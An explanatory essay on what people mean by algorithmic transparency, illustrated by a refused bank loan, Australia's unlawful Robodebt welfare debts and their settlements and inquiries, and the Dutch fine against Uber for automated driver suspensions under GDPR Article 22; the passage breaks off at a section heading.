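# What people ask for when they ask for AI transparency

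## What a demand for transparency can mean

Algorithmic transparency is the disclosure of how a computer system makes or informs decisions about people, so that someone other than its makers can understand, check or change what it does. Banks use such systems to decide who may borrow, welfare agencies use them to look for fraud, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) cites a review of more than 80 ethics guidelines and non-binding rules for artificial intelligence, 87% of which mention transparency. But people who use the word want different things, as the example of a refused loan shows.

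A woman applies to her bank for a loan. A clerk types her income, date of birth and home address into a program, the program returns a risk value of 0.794, and someone in the back office turns her down. The philosopher Zednik discusses a very similar case in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), taken from *Interpretable to Whom?* by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018). The people involved need different information about the program, and the bank could fully satisfy any one of them without telling the others anything they need. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and perhaps what she can do about it. The clerk needs to know much less, for instance that the program requires dates of birth with the year first, because a date in the wrong format produces a meaningless score. A regulator asks whether the program has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of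 risk. If it has, an engineer must find the part of the program that makes that connection and remove it.

### Six demands

An explanation is an account of how or why a system reached a result, fitted to the person who asked. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Bell and colleagues describe it, American lenders that refuse an applicant must already give a specific reason, which they take from a standard list of codes. One code is "Too many recently opened accounts with balances". This is an explanation, but a limited one, because the applicant still doesn't know how many accounts would have been acceptable, and if the accounts belong to a stranger with the same name, the explanation does not get the refusal reversed.

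To get the decision reversed, she has to contest it, which means arguing, with evidence, that it was wrong. She then needs a reviewer, a person who re-examines one decision about one affected person (someone about whom a system makes or informs a decision). Recourse is a different remedy, in which an affected person gets a different result later by changing her own circumstances, for example by closing some accounts and applying again. The usual tool for this is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the result to differ. An applicant with a stranger's debts on her file has strong grounds to contest the decision but nothing about herself to change. An applicant with an accurate file and four new credit cards may have recourse but no grounds to contest. An applicant whom the program marks down for her age may have neither recourse nor grounds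 to contest.

Lawmakers and engineers often mean different things when they discuss transparency. Bell and colleagues list "accountability" and "redress" among the words policymakers prefer, and "explainability" and "recourse" among those technologists prefer. They also discuss the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in 2019, which would make companies assess how far a consumer can contest, correct or appeal a decision. They equate this with what engineers call recourse, but the two are not quite the same. Someone who appeals a refused loan wants the bank to change its mind, while with recourse the bank's judgement stands and the applicant has to do the work of meeting its criteria.

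Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The duty falls on the bank and its managers, since a program has no conduct to justify. A bank that pays a regulator's fine has answered for its conduct, but the applicant's refusal may still stand. Oversight is continuing supervision of a system by people with the information and authority to act on what they find. An overseer watches the program across thousands of applications and may rightly conclude that it works well, even though it was wrong about this applicant. Intervention means stopping, overruling or changing a decision, or changing the system that makes decisions. A branch manager who grants the loan after a phone call has intervened without explaining anything.

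There is some evidence that people feel these differences. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 participants a fictional loan process and varied whether its description included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest. Explanations raised participants' ratings of how fairly the process informed applicants, and the right to contest raised their ratings of how fair the procedure was. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either rating. In an exploratory analysis, it seemed to make the process look less consistent and more open to bias. These ratings concern a fictional process, and an appeal that seems fair may still correct no errors. Even so, they give a real bank little reason to expect that a fuller explanation will substitute for a chance to contest the decision.

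What an affected person needs to know also depends on what she wants to dispute. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, distinguish an explanation, which is a factual account of how a decision was made, from a justification, which measures the decision against a norm. "You opened four accounts" explains a bank's refusal to lend, but whether the bank ought to count new accounts against people is a matter of justification. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, about a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to detect illegal holiday lets. The interviewees wanted someone to help them make sense of the decision, support in contesting it, and a clear view of who was responsible. Schmude et al. (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of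 Public Sector AI*, similarly distinguish descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of the reasons that govern its use. An applicant who objects to automated lending as such needs the normative kind. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, accordingly asks for explanations of why an organisation built and deployed the system, which an explanation of a single score cannot provide.

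### Who gains from an explanation

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight motives for wanting transparency. A developer wants to debug or improve a system. A user wants to understand it well enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances, and society wants to become comfortable with its strengths and limits. A person facing one decision wants to check it and, if necessary, challenge it. An expert, perhaps a regulator, wants to audit the trail of a decision after something has gone wrong, and testers want to monitor the system against safety standards. The company that deploys the system may want people to feel comfortable enough to keep using it, or may want to steer them towards an action such as a purchase. In these last two cases, the explanation is given to users but benefits the company.

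Weller illustrates the danger with a study that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier. Asking without giving a reason worked 60% of the time. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised that to 94%, and adding "because I have to make copies", which is no real reason, raised it to 93%. A letter telling the applicant that she did not meet the bank's lending criteria has about as much content as that second explanation. A photocopier queue is very different from a loan application, but the result is a reason to ask what readers can do with any explanation they are given. A true explanation can also mislead, because a company may choose whichever of many true explanations serves it best.

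The bank may also have reason to withhold information, since Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a system they understand too well. Weller warns against pursuing transparency where it is only a means to something else. If self-driving cars pass demanding safety tests and almost never crash, it may make sense to allow them before anyone fully understands them. By the same reasoning, a regulator whose real concern is discrimination may learn more from the bank's pattern of refusals than from its code.

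### What is inside the program

A system's internals are whatever lies between its inputs and outputs: rules, code, learned weights and the values it computes during a run. They differ greatly between kinds of system.

People write the rules in a rule-based program. One line might refuse anyone who earns less than a fixed amount, and another anyone who has missed three payments in a year. A reader of the code can trace each refusal to the line that caused it.

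A statistical score uses weights instead of yes-or-no rules, and analysts usually estimate those weights from the records of past borrowers. An invented scorecard, for example, might give 30 points for a steady job and 10 for five years at the same address, subtract 12 for each recently opened account with a balance, and set the pass mark at 20. An applicant with the job, the address and four such accounts gets 30 + 10 − 48 = −8, and fails. Anyone with the card can see why she failed and work out that she could pass with 28 points if she had only one such account, but that two would leave her at 16. The card does not show whether 12 points is a reasonable penalty. That depends on how past borrowers with new accounts behaved, and on whose records the analysts used.

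A neural network builds on similar arithmetic. Its ancestor, the perceptron of 1958, multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results, and returns one if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … exceeds a threshold and zero if it does not. Modern networks stack many layers of such units, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Engineers choose the design, the training method and the data, but a learning procedure sets the individual weights. Zednik imagines that the bank's program has learned categories that correspond roughly to character traits such as "persevering" or "foolhardy". An applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme could seem unremarkable to a clerk and still fall into the foolhardy group, although no line of the code mentions foolhardiness.

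Outsiders can have more or less access to all this. Black-box access is the ability only to submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and the values it computes. Black-box access allows more than the name suggests. An investigator can lower the number of accounts in an application one at a time until the refusal becomes an approval, which gives her a counterfactual explanation without reading the weights. She can also submit the same application twice with only the birthplace changed. That test is incomplete, because a program that never receives a birthplace may still get much the same information from an address. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that investigating a past decision requires the system to respond as it did at the time, which can be very costly if the owner updates the model continuously.

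### Opaque to whom

Jenna Burrell's often-cited 2016 article on machine learning distinguishes three reasons people fail to understand a system. A company or government may keep it secret, the reader may lack the technical skill to follow it, or it may be so complex that even a skilled reader with full access cannot work out from its calculations why it made a decision. If a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, a court order can end the secrecy, but that does little for her if she cannot read code. An expert can read the code for her if the bank releases it. Neither helps much with a large neural network, because even the bank's own engineers may have every weight and still be unable to say why the program refused her.

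The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which is about simulations in science and predates the present wave of AI. Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter to knowing how the result came about. These steps can vary with the person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down. Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which a person could never know all the relevant elements, given the kind of being that person is. He thought most computational science was essentially opaque to humans because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow.

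On this definition, the same program can be transparent to the clerk, who knows what to type and what to pass on, and opaque to the applicant. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies the idea to AI and emphasizes whether the responsible person can survey the steps soon enough to use the knowledge. It also notes that physicists relied on some simulations whose workings they could not follow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts like Humphreys' attribute too much to the knower, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from anyone's limitations. If that is right, better training for the reader will not remove it. The relative definition is still more useful for sorting out what people are asking for, because it makes no sense to call a system transparent without saying to whom.

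### The algorithm, the code and the run

Even a skilled reader with full access can understand one aspect of a program but not another. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware used. Creel's main claim is that having one form does not guarantee having another.

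If the bank publishes its scorecard, the applicant has functional transparency, but the card may still not explain her score. A programmer's mistake might make the software count closed accounts as open, which only someone who understands the code would find. Or the code might be correct but the bank pulled a stranger's file, which only the record of her own run would show. Even careful people make coding errors. Creel describes how cosmologists ran the same model on two standard software packages, compared the results, and found errors that their field had not noticed.

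Someone who reads both the algorithm and the code can still miss bad data. Creel's example is the scores that some American courts use to predict reoffending. These scores often count prior arrests, and where police arrest people of one race more readily for the same conduct, the scores carry that bias into sentencing. To see the bias, one has to know how the data was produced.

With a neural network, the usual order of difficulty changes. Given the weights and an input, a patient engineer could in principle trace the response of every unit, and so know, in one sense, how the code produces the result. But the engineer would still lack the algorithm, a statement of the learned rule at a level people can follow. Creel adds that tracing one path from input to output does not make a whole system transparent, since an easy path may only lead to an error message. This limitation matters much more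 to a regulator, who must judge how the program treats everyone, than to the applicant, who mainly cares about one path.

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill because she is writing about the trouble experts have understanding their own tools. An applicant at a bank usually faces the other two obstacles first.

### Looking out and looking inside

Zednik tries to specify who needs which kind of knowledge. He starts from the six roles that Tomsett and colleagues assign to people involved with a machine-learning system. At the bank, creators build and maintain the program, operators such as the clerk enter data and receive the output, and executors in the back office make the decision. The applicant is the decision-subject, the person the decision affects. Past borrowers, whose records trained the program, are its data-subjects, and examiners audit or investigate it.

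Zednik adds to these roles a scheme from David Marr, a vision scientist who argued in 1982 that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why. Answering a what-question means giving the function *f* that takes inputs to outputs, for example from a particular income, birth date and address to 0.794. Answering a why-question means showing that *f* tracks a regularity in the world outside the system, which Zednik writes as *f*′, such as a tendency for real borrowers on low incomes to fall behind with repayments. The algorithmic level covers how the system moves through intermediate states from input to output. The implementational level covers where in the system's physical components this happens.

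On this account, operators mostly ask "what" questions, creators ask "how" and "where", and executors, examiners, past borrowers and affected persons all ask "why". Zednik concludes that many of the people who ask for transparency need to look at the environment in which the system learned and works, rather than inside the system as the image of the black box suggests. Weller retells a well-known example of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies on its test pictures, but may have done so by the snow in the background. The useful discovery in that case is about the photographs. Likewise, if the bank's program penalises foreign birth, the regulator wants to know that it relies on that connection, and has no use for a list of weights.

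The claim is a good corrective, but it needs some qualification. A person who asks for an explanation may have no use for the system's internals and still depend on someone who can read them. One technique Zednik recommends for why-questions, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through a network's weights and activity to find which parts of the input contributed most to the output, which requires white-box access. Another, LIME, needs only black-box access because it queries the system from outside and fits a simple approximation to the answers. The approximation holds only for a limited range of inputs, and it can misrepresent the system.

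Questions also don't match roles so neatly. An applicant with the wrong birth date on file has a what-question, as a clerk would. Tomsett and colleagues hold that examiners need information about a system's internal workings as well as explanations of its outputs. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to role-based schemes in general. A doctor and a patient may both count as executors of a diagnostic system but need quite different explanations of the same result, and some people in almost every role want to check a system for bias.

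Zednik's argument is strongest on intervention, at least where that means changing how a system behaves. He cites a 2018 study in which David Bau and colleagues examined networks that generate pictures of churches. They found the units that responded to trees, switched them off, and got churches without trees, with no loss of quality in the rest of the image. Nobody could do that without looking inside the network. But access to the internals does not guarantee control. Another study that Zednik discusses used a second network to infer which of two strategies a first network followed to work out sums with brackets. It identified the likelier strategy but gave the researchers no obvious way to change it. Some interventions also need no knowledge of the internals. A bank can overrule its program, or switch it off, without understanding it.

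If people's roles are a poor guide to what they need, their demands may be a better one. The table lists who typically makes each demand and the least access that could satisfy it. The last column is a hypothesis, tested against disputes over real systems, including those over Australian welfare debts and a language model's false statements.

| Demand | Who typically makes it | Least access that could satisfy it |
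|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Courts, parliaments, regulators, groups of affected persons | None to the internals; records of who chose the system, on what grounds and with what warnings |
| Intervention: stopping the system or overruling a decision | Affected persons, overseers, courts | None to the internals; the authority to act |
| Contest | Affected persons and their lawyers or unions | The data and grounds for the one decision, and a reviewer who can reverse it |
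| Oversight | Overseers, regulators | Outputs across many cases, with known limits and error rates |
| Explanation | Affected persons | The factors that counted in the one decision, which someone with at least black-box access may have to work out |
| Recourse | Affected persons | Black-box access, direct or through the system's owner |
| Intervention: changing how the system behaves | Engineers, or affected persons and regulators who depend on them | The rules or code; for a neural network, white-box access |

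## Who must answer for Australia's unlawful welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated process that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare benefits it said it had overpaid. The government has since admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on this method. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

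The victims wanted their money back and an admission that the debts were unlawful. Many also wanted accountability from the people responsible, and meeting that demand did not require the program's code.

### How the debts arose

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency within the Department of Human Services. The tax office held separate figures from employers, usually one total for the year. The department had compared the two sets of records for some years, but under Robodebt it used the comparison very differently.

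It divided the tax-office total evenly over the fortnights of the period and compared each average with what the recipient had reported. Where the two differed, it told the recipient to explain the difference. A recipient who did not supply enough information got a debt. According to an official account reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department then cut the benefits of people who still received them, put others on repayment plans, sent debt collectors to those who did not respond, and could seize tax refunds.

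Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses his job. He spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit and truthfully reports that he has earned nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have earned A$1,000 in every one of them. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150, the calculation runs:

(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight

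A$425 × 13 = A$5,525

He owes nothing, but the department now says he owes A$5,525. The tax office's total is correct, but it doesn't show when he earned the money. Averaging is therefore a guess, and it is only sure to be right for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (The New Daily, 2021) reports that Justice Murphy of the Federal Court thought it should have been "obvious" to the government that many welfare recipients don't have such a steady income.

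To show that he doesn't owe the money, the man has to find old payslips and persuade the department to use them. A casual worker told a Senate committee that Centrelink had instructed her to guess her earnings each fortnight and later charged her with a huge debt (evidence reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2022). She handed over some payslips, which "didn't change a thing". According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters also did not explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could not tell whether it was wrong.

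Robodebt's internal workings were therefore so simple that anyone with the tax total and a calculator could have repeated the calculation. Two lines of explanation in a letter would have shown the man where the mistake was. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford worked out what was happening from outside. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls warning about averaging in 2017 while thinking that "they can't possibly have done that". A duty to involve a human in each decision, like the one Uber drivers have invoked, would not have been enough either, because a clerk applying the same rule would have got the same A$5,525.

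### What the victims asked for, and what the courts gave them

Recipients began by contesting their own debts. Some appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions and rejected averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling removed only one person's debt, and the scheme kept running. In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid sought a court ruling on the method itself in a case it brought for a nurse named Madeleine Masterton. The government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide, so the government did not have to answer for its method in her case.

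Deanna Amato's case, the second test case, got further. In November 2019 Justice Davies ordered, with the agreement of both sides, that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. The government abandoned the scheme the same month. Because the government had conceded the point, the court never had to examine who had known what.

The class action, which also began that November, sought more. Its first applicant was Katherine Prygodicz. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government had twice chased her for a debt of more than A$14,000. Her lawyers, Gordon Legal, sought the return of the money and damages for distress. They later added a claim for exemplary damages, which punish a defendant, arguing that the government had known it was acting unlawfully.

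Murphy approved a settlement in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* lists the terms: A$112 million for interest and legal costs, a promise not to pursue certain invalid debts, and the government's consent to declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made. The government also refunded or cancelled debts outside the settlement. The victims therefore got refunds and a form of admission, but no finding about any official. Murphy called the affair a "massive failure of public administration", but was not persuaded that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

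### What the documents revealed

In August 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify and officials to hand over documents. It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard from 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

Beach's judgment quotes her findings at length. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services, which wanted to run the scheme, proposed it to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Lawyers at Social Services replied that the law required a person's actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff added that a debt worked out by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015 ministers were told in a briefing paper that the plan would need a change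 in the law. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, signed the paper on 20 February.

By 3 March the warning had disappeared, and the proposal drafted for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. Holmes thought nobody could have worked out from the proposal alone what the scheme did. But Morrison knew that it used averaging, and Holmes found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

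Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when it was already apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

Many of these documents had never reached the lawyers in the class action. Once they were public, two group members sought to reopen the 2021 settlement and to claim misfeasance in public office. To prove misfeasance, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful, and knew of or recklessly disregarded the harm it would probably do. The government settled again in 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called this potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Beach approved it in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$475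 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, on top of the earlier A$112 million.

About 125,000 people are due to share the compensation. Those who paid money towards an unlawful debt can generally receive a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Others who can show a loss may receive A$1,000. Either group may instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual ones in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the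 litigation has appealed over its share, which Beach set at A$35 million.

The second settlement is strong evidence for the value of records. The government agreed to pay several times as much as in the first settlement after new evidence emerged about who knew that the arithmetic was unlawful. Nobody had learned anything important about the arithmetic itself since 2021. The second settlement was still a compromise, and no court has ruled that any official committed misfeasance.

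### Where accountability failed

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens proposed a widely used model of accountability in 2007. In this model, an actor gives an account to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, accountability is incomplete.

Robodebt had plenty of actors and forums. Ministers and senior officials had signed papers, and Cabinet, the tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could all ask questions. While the scheme ran, the first failure was in the account given to these forums. A forum that gets a false account can reach the wrong judgement even if it asks sensible questions. Cabinet received a proposal that left out averaging. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, and Holmes found that officials had obtained a favourable report by deception.

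The tribunal ruled correctly on individual debts, but it could not stop the scheme, and its rulings did little to inform anyone who could. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings with important legal conclusions, and that the departments tell senior officials about significant ones.

The Royal Commission corrected the account of what had happened, and judgement followed. Since then, consequences for individuals have been the weakest part of the process. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people, Morrison and five senior public servants, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because an investigation would add nothing in the public interest. After criticism and a review of that decision, which Robertson (2025) describes in *Report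 to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, the NACC opened an investigation in April 2025.

The NACC published its findings in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet papers in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

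The rule that made it easier to get an account therefore made it harder to impose consequences. Witnesses who have to answer questions may reveal more if their answers cannot lead to a conviction, so an inquiry has to weigh fuller answers against the ability to impose consequences.

Other sanctions were limited. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of Human Services, had breached the public service's code of conduct. It could not punish those who had left. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that all the investigations that followed the Royal Commission are now complete. One victim, Felicity de Somerville, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment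 plan.

The verdict on Morrison also depends on the forum. Holmes found that he had failed in a minister's duty to inform Cabinet properly, while the NACC found that he had not been corrupt. In a statement reported in AAP News' *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair*, Morrison replied that he had relied on incorrect departmental advice. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. The usual penalty for a minister's failure is political, but his government had already lost office by 2023.

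### Is an inscrutable system an excuse?

If a government can avoid giving an honest account of simple division, it might avoid accounting for a complex system even more easily. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll addressed this worry in a 2018 article, *The fallacy of inscrutability*. He argues that people can always understand a software system at some useful level. They can examine what its makers designed it to do and what they assumed, and compare its inputs with its outputs and its effects on people. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can ask for the reasons behind that decision. In his view, calling the system inscrutable turns attention to the machinery and away from the people who chose it and have the power to keep others from examining it.

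Robodebt fits this argument closely. The Cabinet paper was hard to understand because its drafters left information out. Recipients could not follow their debts because the letters did not show the calculation. Publishing the rule might have helped at the start, and the Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. But Whiteford had identified the flaw by 2017, and the tribunal was also rejecting averaging, so the government had enough information to stop the scheme well before it did.

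It is also an easy case for Kroll, because a person wrote the averaging rule and it did exactly what that person intended. Suppose instead that an agency looks for welfare fraud with a learned model, as some European cities have done, and the model gives an innocent man a high risk score because of some combination of forty inputs. No official chose to penalise that combination. A contractor trained the model on the agency's records, someone else decided what counted as fraud in those records, and a manager set the score at which an investigation starts. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because it seems unfair to blame their makers for behaviour they cannot predict.

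The objection treats fault and cause as one question. Kroll has a good answer on fault. A manager doesn't need to predict every score to know that an agency should test a model before using its output to demand money. If the tests showed many false alarms, the manager knew of the risk, and if there were no tests, the manager is at fault for that. Fault was hard to prove in Robodebt even though the scheme used simple arithmetic. Beach expected that a trial would have depended mainly on what individual officials knew and believed. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) accepts that Withnell may have come to believe sincerely that no new law was needed, but still finds that he had deliberately misled his colleagues.

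The objection is stronger when it comes to cause. With Robodebt, an investigator can show that averaging produced the A$5,525. With the learned model, the high score might come from mislabelled training records, from a real pattern that happens not to apply to this man, or from a fault that the contractor introduced in an update. Different people would be responsible for these causes. Identifying the right one may require the exact version of the model and its training data, and sometimes white-box access. A court could hold the agency liable to the man without knowing the cause, but it could not fairly divide the blame between the agency and its contractor.

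### Records that would answer the question

In later work (2021), Kroll asks for traceability, meaning records that connect a system's behaviour to the decisions people made when they designed, built and used it. The table applies the idea to Robodebt and to a learned model. The entries for the learned model are proposals.

| Record | What a forum could establish | In Robodebt | For a learned model |
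|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, with its date and readers | Who knew the method might be unlawful | The 2014 advice from Social Services | Advice on the use of the data and on discrimination |
| Proposals and approvals | Who chose the method, and what they told those who approved it | The February 2015 briefing and the March Cabinet paper | Who chose the training data, the definition of fraud and the cut-off score |
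| Test results | Whether anyone could have foreseen the errors | A comparison of averaged debts with debts worked out from payslips | Error rates overall and for different groups, before and after each update |
| Decision logs | What produced one result | The tax total, the reported income and the averaged figure | The inputs, the score, the model version and what staff did next |
| Complaints and rulings, with replies | When warnings arrived and who dismissed them | Tribunal rulings against averaging | Overturned decisions and the changes that followed |

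The first two rows mattered most in Robodebt, and no decision log could have replaced them. A perfect log of the man's case would show that the program correctly divided A$26,000 by 26, but not that lawyers had warned against doing so. The third and fourth rows matter more with a learned model, because its design papers cannot explain an individual score.

Officials who expect a forum to read their records may also write less down. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations are meant to prevent this. An agency that leaves legal advice in draft should record why, and within three months should either finalise the advice or document its decision not to. Cabinet proposals should include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. The Ombudsman should log its communications with a department it is investigating. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from keeping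 a document confidential merely because it is a Cabinet document.

The government accepted all the recommendations it counted, at least in principle. BTW Media reports that the government's March 2026 update still listed as unfinished important work on a framework for automated decisions and on auditing them. Someone would also need the power to demand better records. The 2014 advice already existed when Murphy approved the first settlement, but it took an inquiry with powers of compulsion to disclose it to the people the scheme had charged.

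## Uber drivers' demand for a human decision

According to the Dutch data protection authority, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software could stop drivers from working without anyone at the company looking at their cases. The software tracked drivers' behavior and passenger ratings, and it blocked a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or the driver's rating fell too low. The drivers who complained wanted to see the evidence against them and to have a person consider their side. Unlike most victims of Robodebt, they objected to the lack of a human decision as well as to the result.

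### The complaint, the fine and the appeal

The software looked for patterns such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare, or trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete them, the Reuters journalist Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block. A low rating could also lead to a temporary block, or to a permanent one if the rating stayed low.

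In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of 171 drivers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator led the investigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three fines that resulted from the complaint. The first was €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers. The second was €290 million in July 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. The third, announced on 21 August 2026, was €824,990,000, for the automated blocks and for telling drivers too little about them.

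PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* explains the size of the third fine. The maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the regulator could have fined it about €1.78 billion and chose a little under half of that. The drivers receive none of this money, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

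Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivation, and that only a few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which are a large part of the case. The regulator has not published its own count, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers lost income. A small total would be a reason to reduce the fine, but it would not make the blocks lawful, because the GDPR protects each driver individually.

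Uber has appealed, and the courts had not made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarised the case on 8 October 2026. Uber is also contesting the two earlier fines. It has stopped the practices the regulator objected to.

### What Article 22 prohibits

The main rule in the case is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although the article is worded as a right, Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar in Amsterdam, describes it as a prohibition. On that reading, a company must comply even if no driver has objected.

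A company may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

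If a person makes a genuine assessment before the decision, the decision is not "solely" automated and the prohibition does not apply. If an exception allows the company to decide automatically, a person must be available afterwards to reconsider the decision. In its defence, Uber mentions both human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute a suspension. But if no exception applies, letting drivers dispute an automated block does not make the block lawful.

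A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European regulators anticipated this in guidance quoted by the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog (2022). They treat a decision as human if a person assesses the case and takes other factors into account, but the person's involvement must be more than symbolic.

A related problem arises when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor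 score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would have duties towards the applicant but not know how the score arose, while the agency would know but have no such duties.

After SCHUFA, a court will ask how closely the outcome follows the score, so a lender cannot just point to the person who signed the refusal. The judgment sets no threshold. A lender that rejects nearly everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, but one that overrides the score in a fifth of cases is harder to classify.

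### Why the reviews at Uber were only symbolic

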